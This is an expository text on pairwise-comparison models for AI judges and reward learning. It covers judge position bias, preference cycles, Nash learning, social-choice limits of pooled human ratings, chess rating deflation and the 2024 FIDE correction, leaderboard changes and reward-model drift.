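The order in which responses were shown strongly affected the judges in these studies. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the order changed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo produced far more cycles on instructions where order affected its preferences, but it still produced some where order made no difference. Averaging over both orders gave 17–44% fewer cycles than using one random order for GPT-4-Turbo, but slightly more for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The increase occurred because averaging out a strong bias leaves preferences close to 50%, where small errors decide the winner.

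In the experiment on summaries, swapping the order of the two summaries changed the winner in 24–53% of pairs when judges had to choose one. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge more often favoured the summary next to the article, whether it came first or second. A judge's position bias therefore depends partly on how the prompt is laid out.

The low rate of cycles in that experiment was measured on a selected group of triples. Only 117 to 365 of the 800 triples in each combination had consistent winners in both orders, and these were probably the easier ones. Even zero cycles in 117 triples is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%. The result shows that verdicts that stay the same when the order changes are nearly transitive, but it provides little evidence about close calls.

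*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains why position bias is easier to correct than most others. Swapping the order changes nothing except the order, so the data can identify the bias. By contrast, comparisons alone can't separate a judge's liking for some feature of a response from the response's quality. The correction adds one number, $\alpha$, to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{first beats second}) = \sigma(s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{second}} + \alpha)$$

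Wang and colleagues fitted their scores this way. Using a single $\alpha$ per judge assumes that the bias is the same for every pair, so comparing each pair in both orders is still worthwhile.

Allowing ties does not reliably make judgments more consistent. It increased cycles in the AlpacaEval experiments, and it increased disagreement between orders in six of eight combinations in the summary experiment. Zarei and colleagues got better results when judges scored four criteria separately, wrote an analysis first and could declare a tie. Together, the analysis and the tie option reduced disagreement by 44–65%. However, the same summary won in both orders in only 9–29% of comparisons, mostly because the judges declared so many ties.

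### Are any cycles real?

Chawla and colleagues looked for intransitivity that neither noise nor the order of presentation could explain. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each model judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt. The researchers measured how far the win rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity and compared the shortfall with that in simulations based on a single ordering and a flexible curve.

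In nearly all cases, no single ordering fit the judgments. The violations remained statistically significant for every model and set even when the researchers held the wording and presentation order fixed. But with so many repeated judgments, even a small violation can be statistically significant.

Some of the inconsistency came from unstable judgments of particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to treat Denver sometimes as one of the largest American cities and sometimes as one of the smallest in the set. Triples that included Denver broke strong transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% on average. Chawla and colleagues therefore propose that a model's choices come from a mixture of several transitive orderings. The mixture often predicted new pairs better than a single ordering did, but they have no independent evidence that the separate orderings exist inside the models.

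*Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats most cycles in AI judgments as random error to remove, but acknowledges that some may be genuine because responses can excel in different ways. For example, a judge might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for originality.

Standard human preference datasets can't show how common such cycles are in people's judgments. The pairs in HH-RLHF are isolated, so they contain no cycles. Most of the 1.3 million human preferences that Jahan and colleagues collected come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. The comment with the higher vote score counts as preferred, so these preferences can't form a cycle. Developers may also remove cycles that do appear. When a comparison in a cycle contradicts a trusted reward model, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects it or gives it less weight. The trusted model gives each response one score, so it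 must contradict at least one comparison in every cycle, genuine or not. The next section covers cycles that appear when a dataset pools people whose individual preferences are transitive.

### Models that allow cycles

Multidimensional Elo, which David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps the ordinary score and gives each item extra coordinates. With two of them, $x$ and $y$, the model is

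$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B + x_A y_B - y_A x_B)$$

The extra term changes sign when A and B swap places, as it should. The model reproduces the 70% cycle when the three scores are equal and A, B and C are a third of a turn apart on a circle of radius 0.99. The model needs three numbers per item instead of one, and the data must contain enough loops to estimate them.

A general preference model does the same job for new text. One version is a neural network that reads two responses together and predicts which one wins. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that the computation needed to rank candidates this way grows with the square of their number. For example, the 500 responses in the earlier best-of-500 tests form 124,750 pairs. Another version computes a list of numbers for each response and combines two lists with a formula like the one above. It needs only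 one pass of the network per response, but it limits the kinds of cycles the model can represent.

*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) works with the whole table of log-odds. The table is skew-symmetric, meaning the entry for B over A is minus the entry for A over B. Bradley–Terry allows only tables built from score differences, which have rank 2 at most. Lee and Chen allow any skew-symmetric table but limit its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which favours tables with a few strong patterns. Their method reliably finds the best fit, while earlier methods of this kind could get stuck on a poor solution or needed heavy computation.

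The extra freedom requires more data. Lee and Chen prove that the average squared error in the win rates falls with the square root of the number of comparisons per item, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons. No method can do better in general. For Bradley–Terry scores on a well-connected graph, the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about twice as many. Lee and Chen's result also assumes that all pairs are about equally likely to be compared.

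Modeling cycles can improve predictions where cycles are common. In the video game StarCraft II, players choose between strategies that counter one another. In Lee and Chen's best model of professional matches, more than 70% of the triples violated stochastic transitivity, and the model predicted results better than Bradley–Terry. Their method also performed well for professional tennis, where transitivity largely holds.

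### How Nash learning works

If preferences run in a circle, training needs a target other than the highest score. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two language models. Both respond to the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its response. The target is a Nash equilibrium, a model that no other model can beat more than half the time.

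For the 70% cycle, the solution is to produce A, B and C equally often. If C instead beats A 90% of the time, the solution is 25% A, 50% B and 25% C. Bradley–Terry scores from equal numbers of comparisons would put C first. Nash learning gives B the most weight because a model that mostly produced C would lose to one that produced B.

The two models can't simply keep switching to whatever beats the other. Against A the best reply is C, against C it is B, and against B it is A again, so training would go round forever. Munos and colleagues prevent this by making the current model compete with a blend of itself and the starting model. Each round has two steps:

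$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_0(y)^{\eta\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \text{ beats } \tilde\pi_t)}$$

Each iteration first blends the current model $\pi_t$ with the starting model $\pi_0$, then makes each response more likely the more often it beats responses from the blend. The step size is $\eta$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is pulled towards $\pi_0$, as in KL-regularised training. If $\eta$ is small enough, the process converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty included.

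Nash learning requires a preference model and repeated comparisons with sampled opponents, while ordinary training needs only one score per response. The trained model may also choose randomly among several responses by design, so two users with the same prompt can get responses that a judge would not rate equally. Without the penalty, a response that beats every other response even 51% of the time gets all the probability. In return, Nash learning provides a worst-case guarantee, known as its distortion ratio, which the next section discusses.

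### When one score is enough

For many uses, a single score is still the better choice. A cyclic part of 0.1 logits changes a win rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. Measuring the log-odds of one evenly matched pair to that precision takes about 400 comparisons, so a model with extra coordinates would mostly fit noise unless it could pool evidence from many pairs. Scores also take little compute and give a ranking that people can read.

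The choice of comparisons still matters. When Xu and colleagues ranked their 20 models by win rate against a single baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank across all baselines. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons between all the models removed the dependence on a single baseline and produced rankings that agreed better with people's. A later section covers tournament designs that need fewer comparisons.

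A cyclic part can be small across a whole dataset and still decide the order of close candidates. If two responses differ by 2 logits, a cyclic part of 0.3 hardly matters, but if they differ by 0.1, it can change which one wins. Best-of-n selection often has to choose between responses this close. A developer can check for this problem by having the judge compare every pair of top responses several times in both orders. If each response still clearly loses to another, their scores cannot identify a best response, and neither can more comparisons of the same kind.

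## Whose preferences does a single score represent?

The circular preferences in the last section could all have come from a single judge, but training data usually pools votes from many people. Their votes can differ because of error or disagreement. Errors happen when a rater misreads a response or can't separate two close ones, and the same rater might vote differently tomorrow. Raters disagree when, for example, one wants a short answer and another wants a thorough one, and each would vote the same way every time. A Bradley–Terry fit gives each response one score and ignores who voted, so it treats both error and disagreement as noise around a shared opinion.

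### Sixty percent against forty

Suppose 60% of raters value A above B by 2 logits, and 40% value B above A by 10. The first group votes for A 88% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins 52.8% of the votes. Scores fitted to these votes put A 0.11 logits ahead, but B's average utility is 2.8 logits higher (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8).

The votes would look the same if every rater preferred A by 0.11 logits. Asking each rater twice would distinguish the two cases. If both answers depend only on the rater's preferences, the nearly indifferent raters would repeat their first answer about 50% of the time, and the divided raters 87% of the time. Most preference datasets don't include repeated judgments from the same rater.

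A small margin can have a large effect. In KL-regularised training with $\beta$ at 0.05, a model that starts out producing A and B equally often ends up producing A 91% of the time. The result also depends on who does the rating, since B would win if the first group made up less than 57% of raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a model trained on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors optimises an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences.

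Average utility isn't obviously the right target either. A logit measures how consistently someone chooses, so the second group may choose more carefully rather than care more about the outcome. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional Preference Learning* that averaging also gives great influence to people with extreme preferences, which can be dangerous.

The term "hidden context" covers anything that affects a vote but isn't an input to the reward model, including error and the rater's identity. If hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every response, the fit still ranks responses by average utility. Without such an assumption, no method can always recover that ranking, even from unlimited comparisons. In one example, a college-admissions chatbot has mostly high-income users. Most of them prefer answers that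 leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training removes information that matters a great deal to a minority.

### The voting rule inside the fit

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that pooled preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate against the others. The proof needs only the condition from the first section, that expected wins equal actual wins at the best-fitting scores. If raters compare every pair equally often, a response with a higher score has more expected wins, so the response with more actual wins must have the higher score.

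Borda count favours responses that many people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) mentions the classic criticism that this rewards blandness.

The ranking of two responses can also depend on a third. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Across all pairwise comparisons, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first even though three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue beats red 3–2.

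Developers often replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues note that the fit then follows a different rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. Blue wins under this rule. But the rule ignores the size of each majority, so in the 60–40 example the minority's votes would disappear from the data.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle even when each rater's ranking is consistent. If three raters rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2–1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows. This can't be true in general, because when a very large number of raters rank three responses at random, the chance of a majority cycle is only about 9%. That chance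 does approach certainty as the number of randomly ranked responses grows.

### Adding a near-duplicate

Suppose seven of ten raters rank A above B above C, and the other three rank B above C above A. Then someone adds C′, a paraphrase of C. Raters split evenly between C and C′ and rank both the same way against A and B.

| Response | Wins among A, B and C | Wins after adding C′ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 21 |
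| B | 13 | 23 |
| C | 3 | 8 |
| C′ | – | 8 |

Adding the paraphrase of C moves A from 0.16 logits ahead of B to 0.27 behind, although seven of the ten raters still like A best. B gains because every rater prefers it to C, and that advantage is then counted twice. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so this can easily happen by accident.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proved that the standard fit has this weakness and proposed giving less weight to responses that resemble others. If C and C′ each count half, A is back to 14 wins and B to 13. In a test with one prompt and AI raters, near-duplicates changed the standard rewards significantly more than the weighted ones. But someone has to choose the measure of similarity. Two answers that differ only by "not" may have almost identical embeddings but deserve very different rewards.

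### Reversing a unanimous preference

When each response has its own score and every pair is compared equally often, the fit never reverses a unanimous preference, because it ranks responses by Borda count and the response that everyone prefers has the higher count. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this guarantee fails when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

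A simplified version of their construction uses two features and three options, with A at (2, 1), B at (1, 1) and C at (0, 0). Suppose 60% of raters value the sum of the two features, and 40% want the first feature to be as low as possible. The groups rank A, B and C in opposite orders. The best-fitting weights are 0.27 for the first feature and zero for the second, even though most raters value the second as much as the first.

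A near-copy of C at (−0.01, 0.02) gets a lower reward than C, even though both groups prefer the copy. Adding this copy to the data, along with near-copies of A and B, barely changes the weights, so the reversal remains. The groups' large disagreements over A, B and C determine the weights, and the small difference they agree on has almost no influence.

Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with Bradley–Terry and a wide range of other losses, even when every rater ranks every response. Their proof contains an incorrect value, but the error is fixable. The same losses can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking when a linear reward could express it. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the unanimity result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with limited weights. For linear rewards, unanimity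 holds if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Real data won't meet that condition exactly, but the condition suggests that choosing or reweighting pairs could help.

Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, which fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the responses that a linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. The rule satisfies both requirements if a linear reward can reproduce each rater's ranking. But it fixes only the order of the responses, while KL-regularised training also depends on the margins. Hollender and Kraiczy also doubt that following the majority is always desirable. If 51% of raters want one thing and 49% want another, a strict majority rule gives the 49% nothing, when a compromise might be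 better.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured how often such reversals occur in real rankings. They sampled 500 votes in which five people had each ranked four AI-written statements. A linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. Their own method, which penalises reversals directly, reduced these rates to 0.44% and 1.72%. They tested both methods on the pairs they had fitted, so the results don't show which would rank new responses better. The results do suggest that a linear Bradley–Terry reward commonly overrides majority preferences in practice but seldom reverses unanimous ones.

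### Modelling the raters

Another approach is to estimate how reliable each rater is. Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013, gives rater $k$ a reliability $q_k$:

$$P(k \text{ picks } A \text{ over } B) = q_k\,\sigma(s_A - s_B) + (1 - q_k)\,\sigma(s_B - s_A)$$

A rater with $q_k = 1$ follows the scores, one with $q_k = 0.5$ guesses, and one with $q_k = 0$ systematically picks the wrong side. FactorBT, a 2019 successor by Nadezhda Bugakova and colleagues, also accounts for irrelevant influences such as a response's position on the screen. These models make sense when a question has a right answer and each rater votes many times. A rater's reliability is impossible to estimate from a single vote.

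When raters disagree about values, the same models can do harm by turning a difference in taste into a very large score advantage for one side. In the 60–40 example, Crowd-BT can fit the votes perfectly by putting A 10 logits above B, with the first group 88% reliable and the second always wrong. It fits them equally well by putting B 10 logits above A, with the second group always right and the first usually wrong.

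Siththaranjan and colleagues instead predict a range of utilities for each response. In one version the reward model gives a mean $\mu$ and a variance $v$, and the chance that A beats B is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{v_A + v_B}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A large variance is a warning that raters may disagree about the response or may have judged it by different standards.

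To test this, researchers trained reward models on HH-RLHF without saying which labels reflected helpfulness and which harmlessness, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1% of these prompts. A model that predicted a full distribution of utilities for each answer did so on 13.4% when the researchers ranked answers by the bottom 1% of that distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement on harmful prompts came from the cautious ranking, since without it the distributional model scored the harmful answer higher on 32.1% of them.

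Caution suits safety better than humour, because the best joke may be one that some people hate. The variances are hard to estimate, because many combinations of means and variances produce the same 52.8% vote share. The formula also treats opinions of A and B as independent, even though the same rater holds both.

### The distortion ratio

How much average utility can a method lose by seeing only comparisons? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define the distortion ratio as

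$$\max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained model}}$$

A ratio of 1 is perfect, and a ratio of 2 means that users can end up with half the utility they could have had. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u_x - u_y))$. The constant $\kappa$ (the paper's $\beta$) measures how reliably votes follow utilities. The bounds use the quantity

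$$D = \frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}}$$

| Method | No limit on distance from the starting model | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least $D$ | At least $D$ |
| Nash learning | Exactly $D$ | Exactly $D$ |
| Standard preference training (RLHF or DPO) | Above $D$, at most $D^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ |

If users pick a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 1% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 4.6, $D$ is 2.34 and $D^2$ is 5.5. For large $\kappa$, the worst case for standard training without a limit is at least about twice that of Nash learning. Nash learning, covered in the last section, trains a model that no other model can beat more than half the time.

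$D$ comes from the curve of the logistic function. With $\kappa$ at 4.6, the strongest possible preference moves a user's vote 49 percentage points away from an even split, but very weak preferences move votes 2.34 times as much per unit of utility. A majority with weak preferences can therefore cancel out a minority with strong ones, so that votes on every pair split evenly and no method can find the response that the minority strongly prefers.

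The exponential result for standard training uses an example with three responses, A, B and C. Raters mostly compare A and B with C, which the starting model almost never produces. A tiny minority loves B, so B does slightly better than A against C and gets the higher score, even though most users prefer A to B. The KL limit keeps the trained model from producing C, so it produces B almost every time. When the sampling favours particular pairs instead of drawing the two responses independently, the ratio has no upper limit.

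These results assume unlimited comparisons, a single prompt, a separate score for each response and the same $\kappa$ for every user. With several comparisons per user, the lower bound covers only methods that rarely choose a response that loses to every other response by majority vote. The exponential example also requires raters to see a mix of responses very different from the starting model's. In ordinary preference data the two mixes are often similar, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be in that case.

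Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, but it doesn't always make the best choice. The 60–40 example corresponds to $\kappa = 10$, with utility differences of 0.2 and 1, so average utility is 0.12 for A and 0.40 for B. Without a KL penalty, Nash learning picks A, as standard training does, because A wins most votes. B's average utility is 3.3 times A's, which is within the bound of 5.0.

### Separate rewards for groups

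If the disagreement is between identifiable groups, a developer can train a reward for each. MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns rewards for clusters of raters and then trains one model to do as well as possible for the worst-off cluster. This protects minorities, but a small cluster that dislikes everything can end up controlling the result. Finding the clusters also takes more data. Gölz and colleagues point out that clustering is hopeless when unlabelled users give one comparison each. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population.

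In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) instead serve different responses to different users. Their method needs one comparison per user and a list of groups, which may overlap. It matches the bound $D$ for every group at once, and improves on it when members of a group like the same responses.

They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person, in which the higher-rated coffee always won. For the group that each method served worst, the best fixed mix of coffees gave 1.08 times as much utility as the group-based method and 1.28 times as much as Nash learning. Without training, all four coffees are served equally often, and the ratio was 1.12. Nash learning therefore left some groups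 worse off than no training, although it raised average utility. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to a question. The ratios were 1.07 for the group-based method and 1.36 for Nash learning.

These figures support the objection that worst-case bounds are poor predictors of results on typical data. When the higher-rated option always wins, $\kappa$ and the bound are both infinite, yet Nash learning's measured ratio was only 1.28. But the tests also limited how bad the results could be, because a KL limit stopped every method, and the benchmark, from serving any one coffee more than about 73% of the time. The researchers didn't test standard preference training, which has the worst bounds. They also chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data. A developer would also have to choose groups, and members of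 any group left out would get no guarantee of their own.

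## Why do ratings drift over time, and do rewards drift too?

The fits described so far pooled their comparisons as if judges had made them all at once. But chess federations and leaderboards publish new scores for years, and people compare them with the old ones. Old and new scores aren't comparable if they drift, meaning that the same score comes to represent a different level of quality. Chess has the longest record of drift.

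### Where rating points come from

In the prison tournaments, as elsewhere, games between players with the same step size $K$ moved points from one player to another without changing the pool's total. The total changes when players join or leave, or when a special rule adds points.

In this example, 100 equally strong players are all rated 1600. A newcomer enters with a correct rating of 1200, then improves until they are as strong as the others. The ratings still predict that the newcomer will score 9% against any of them, but the true expected score is now 50%. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) gives the average rating change per game as $K$ times the difference between these two figures. With $K$ at 20, the newcomer gains 8.2 points per game on average and the opponent loses 8.2.

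The newcomer eventually takes almost 400 points from the other players, about 4 from each, although their skill hasn't changed. All 101 players settle at 1596. After 25 such newcomers, all 125 players would be at 1520. This is deflation, because players with the same skill now have lower ratings. We can't detect it from game results, since equal ratings still correctly predict even games.

Elo (1978) gave a general rule in *The Rating of Chessplayers Past and Present* that a player who enters at $R_i$ and leaves at $R_q$ takes $R_q - R_i$ points out of the pool. If someone enters at 1600, declines and retires at 1400, the remaining players keep the 200 points that person lost, which produces inflation. Newcomers who start too high also cause inflation when they lose points to everyone else.

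Football clubs rarely play outside their own league, so a league's ratings can drift in the same way. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) explains that clubs joining a league may bring in more points than departing clubs take out. The imbalance is small each season, but over 25 seasons it noticeably shifts the whole league's ratings.

### Step size and game order

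The newcomer needs about 80 games to get within 50 points of the right rating with $K$ at 20, and about 40 games with $K$ at 40. If the opponents' $K$ is also 40, they lose as many points as the newcomer gains. If their $K$ stays at 20, they lose only 200 points when the newcomer gains 400, so the total rises by 200. FIDE gives most juniors the same $K$ of 40 as newcomers, which offsets some deflation. But the chess statistician Jeff Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, points out that juniors mostly play each other, and those games add no points even if both players are improving.

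How many points an opponent loses depends on when they play the newcomer. An opponent who draws with the newcomer at the start loses 8.2 points, while one who draws when the newcomer has reached 1550 loses only 1.4. Elo suggested calculating newcomers' ratings first after each tournament, then using them to update their opponents' ratings. This mattered because, in Elo's data from large US tournaments, juniors rated under 1700 gained 30.8 points on average, and adults rated over 1700 lost 10.7.

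### The 2024 chess correction

By 2023, FIDE's ratings exaggerated the differences between players. Sonas found that players with a 200-point advantage had scored 68% over the previous five years, instead of the expected 76%. Against opponents rated about 1400, players rated near 1000 performed as if rated 1144, and players rated near 2000 performed as if rated 1731. Between ratings of 1000 and 2000, real differences were about 60% as large as the published ones.

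These results show that the scale had stretched, because game results depend on the differences between ratings. They don't directly show that ratings had fallen overall. Sonas connects the stretching to the fall through newcomers' first ratings. In 2010–2013, newcomers who started in the 1100s gained an average of 22 points in their first 15 games, so they had started too low. Those who started above 2000 lost points, and the gains and losses roughly balanced. From 2015 on, newcomers most often started between 1000 and 1199, and those who did took points mainly from other players near the bottom, so lower ratings fell faster than higher ones.

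Some of the shortfall would occur even without deflation, because ratings contain random errors and players who appear to be 200 points ahead are usually ahead by less. The shortfall grew over about 15 years, which fits Sonas's account, but an influx of players with few games would also have made the ratings noisier and so increased the shortfall.

Average error per move, which is measured independently of ratings, supports the case for deflation. ChessBase's *The Elo ratings* used it and found that a player in 2019 was stronger than one with the same rating in 2000. Better-memorised openings may explain part of the improvement. In October 2023, FIDE published Sonas's estimate that deflation had reached the world's top 1,000 players.

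On 1 March 2024, FIDE raised every rating below 2000 by this formula:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R + 0.4\,(2000 - R)$$

FIDE added rating points to about 350,000 players, according to *FIDE Adds Rating Points to More Than 300,000 Players*. A player rated 1000 moved to 1400, and one rated 1500 moved to 1700. The gap between them shrank from 500 points to 300, which cut the stronger player's predicted score from 95% to 85%.

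FIDE also raised the minimum rating to 1400 and restored a rule that counts any gap above 400 points as 400. To keep newcomers from starting too low, it added two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents to their first results. These draws pull extreme ratings towards a fixed value, like the penalty in the earlier section on connectivity. When Sonas recalculated the 2022 and 2023 ratings as if FIDE had made the correction in January 2022, the gap between predicted and actual scores shrank by about two-thirds.

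### What has happened since

The chess coach Vlad Ghita (vladchess, 2024) found in *FIDE rating changes* that players who joined in the first seven months after the correction had an average rating of 1571. The previous year's newcomers would have averaged 1599 under the new formula, so the imaginary draws had not visibly raised starting ratings.

vladchess (2025), in *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, reported that the average rating was falling by about 1 point a month. This is weak evidence of deflation, because the list had about half a million players and gained 3,500 a month. If newcomers entered about 140 points below the average, they would cause the whole fall without taking a point from anyone.

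The correction also couldn't remove differences between countries, because it gave the same bonus to everyone with the same rating. In *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, Ghita analysed almost 200,000 international games from 2025 and found that Vietnamese players performed 101 points above their ratings and Swiss players 64 points below. Such differences correct themselves slowly, because more than 80% of FIDE-rated games that year were between players from the same country.

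FIDE has since had to adjust the new rules. Players who fell below 1400 became unrated, and a fault kept some of them from returning to the list properly, so FIDE reprocessed the results. In October 2025, FIDE stopped applying the 400-point rule to players rated 2650 or higher. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings May 2026* (2026) mentions talk of deflation among the elite after Hikaru Nakamura's fall left Magnus Carlsen the only player above 2800, but one player's poor tournament is little evidence of a general trend.

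A better test is to follow a group whose average skill should stay about the same. The US Chess Federation uses established, active players aged 35 to 45. In *Ratings Committee Report*, Glickman (2026) found that this group's ratings had recovered modestly after the federation made bonus points easier to earn, but were still below the target, roughly the level of late 1997. The test assumes that 40-year-old tournament players today are about as good as those in 1997, and if they are better, the federation's target is too low.

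### What the repairs hold constant

Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, criticised Elo ratings for treating every rating as equally precise. The earlier Glicko system gives each player a ratings deviation, $RD$, which measures uncertainty. While a player is inactive, it grows according to

$$RD = \min\left(350,\ \sqrt{RD_0^2 + c^2 t}\right)$$

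where $RD_0$ is the deviation after the last game, $t$ is the number of rating periods missed and $c$ sets how fast uncertainty grows.

With $c^2$ at 1,200, a rating deviation of 50 grows to 180 after 25 missed periods. If the returning player then beats an equally rated opponent whose deviation is 50, the winner gains 73 points and the opponent loses only 6. If the returning player loses, they drop 73 points and the opponent gains 6. The returning player's outdated rating therefore has little effect on the opponent's rating. But Glicko treats an absent player as equally likely to have improved or declined, so it doesn't prevent drift when most returning players or newcomers are improving.

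Whole-history rating, which Rémi Coulom proposed in 2008, fits a rating for each player at each date. It uses all the games at once and penalises large changes in a player's rating over short periods. If the newcomer in the earlier example later performs like a 1600 player, the fit can revise the newcomer's past ratings and restore points to past opponents.

However, in whole-history rating, games played on a given date only determine the differences between players' ratings, just as comparisons within a prompt only determine the differences between rewards. Adding 50 points to everyone's 2010 ratings changes no prediction about games played in 2010. Only the penalty on rating changes links one year to the next, and it favours the smallest changes, so the ratings would stay flat if everyone improved by the same amount.

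An anchor avoids this problem if its quality is constant. A fixed version of a chess program on fixed hardware plays at the same strength every year, so ratings measured against it can show whether all human players have improved. The anchor needs regular games against many players, because a few games would measure the overall level of the ratings poorly.

### Scores on AI leaderboards

A language model whose weights don't change is a better anchor than a human player. A leaderboard that refits all its votes together also avoids order effects. Its scores can still move when the other models, the voters or the prompts change.

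The three items in the first section have ratings of 1208, 969 and 823, with the average fixed at 1000. If a fourth item is added 200 points above the best, the original three must each fall by 102 points, to 1106, 867 and 721, to keep that average, although none has become worse. Fixing the lowest item's rating at 823 instead would leave all three unchanged, but every other rating would rise if voters later came to dislike that item's style.

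Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records several changes that can move scores on the public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena:

| Date | Change | What changed behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | Less weight for frequently occurring comparisons | Comparison distribution |
| 13 January 2026 | More consistent filtering of votes | Votes included |
| 5 May 2026 | Score for the image generator gpt-image-2 extended to all users | Voters |
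| 12 May 2026 | Votes from some ordinary chats included | Prompts and voting conditions |
| 12 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 votes from before July dropped on four leaderboards | Period covered |
| 4 August 2026 | Scores for two Cosmos3 image generators based on different servers | The system being scored |

The May votes came from chats that Arena had turned into comparisons between two models, with longer and harder prompts and more coding. Voters favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had written the previous replies, so Arena added terms to the fit to correct for both. It warned that scores might still shift slightly. Since September 2025, it has also marked scores as "preliminary" for models that were tested anonymously before release and have received few votes since.

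Retired models stay in Arena's fit even though they no longer appear on the leaderboard. Their old comparisons help link current models to one another. The safest way to compare two models is to use the difference between their scores in the same fit, rather than a score from last year and another from today.

### Three ways for rewards to drift

Retraining a reward model can change its zero point and its scale. A new training run can produce different per-prompt offsets even if it learns the same preferences. The scale is less arbitrary because it determines the predicted win rates, but a stronger regularization penalty or a shorter training run can shrink all the margins.

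Changing the judges is different because it can change the preferences themselves. If the old judges chose the better response in a pair 80% of the time and the new ones do so 65% of the time, the margin falls from 1.39 to 0.62 logits. The new judges may be less consistent, in which case all the margins should shrink by about the same factor. But if they prefer long answers and the old judges preferred short ones, no rescaling can convert one set of rewards into the other. Having both groups judge the same pairs would show which is happening.

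The third case can occur even with a fixed reward model, because during training the language model may start to write responses unlike those in the comparison data. Each response still gets the same reward, but a high reward may no longer predict that people will like the response. The average reward can then rise without the responses getting better, partly because training favours responses that the reward model overrates. A later section covers this problem.

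### A threshold after retraining

Suppose a developer accepts every response with a reward above 2. The table shows the rewards for four responses before and after the reward model is retrained. The new model has learned the same margins within each prompt, but its rewards are 1.5 lower for the maths responses and 1 higher for the poems.

| Response | Old reward | New reward | New reward with averages matched | Margin over reference, both models |
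|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answer | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.85 | 1.7 |
| Maths reference | 1.4 | −0.1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Poem | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.55 | 1.8 |
| Poem reference | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0 |

The maths answer and the poem both pass under the old model, but only the poem passes under the new one. Tests that compare responses to the same prompt wouldn't detect this change. Adding 0.25 to all the new rewards makes the averages match, but the maths answer still fails. If responses must instead beat the reference response by a margin of 1.5, the same two pass under both models.

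### Linking old and new rewards

The margins in the last column require a shared reference response for every prompt, which is practical for a fixed test set but harder for new questions from users. With a single reference, every margin depends on how accurately the model scores that one response, so several are safer. If the margins between the references have all changed by the same factor, the developer can also correct the scale.

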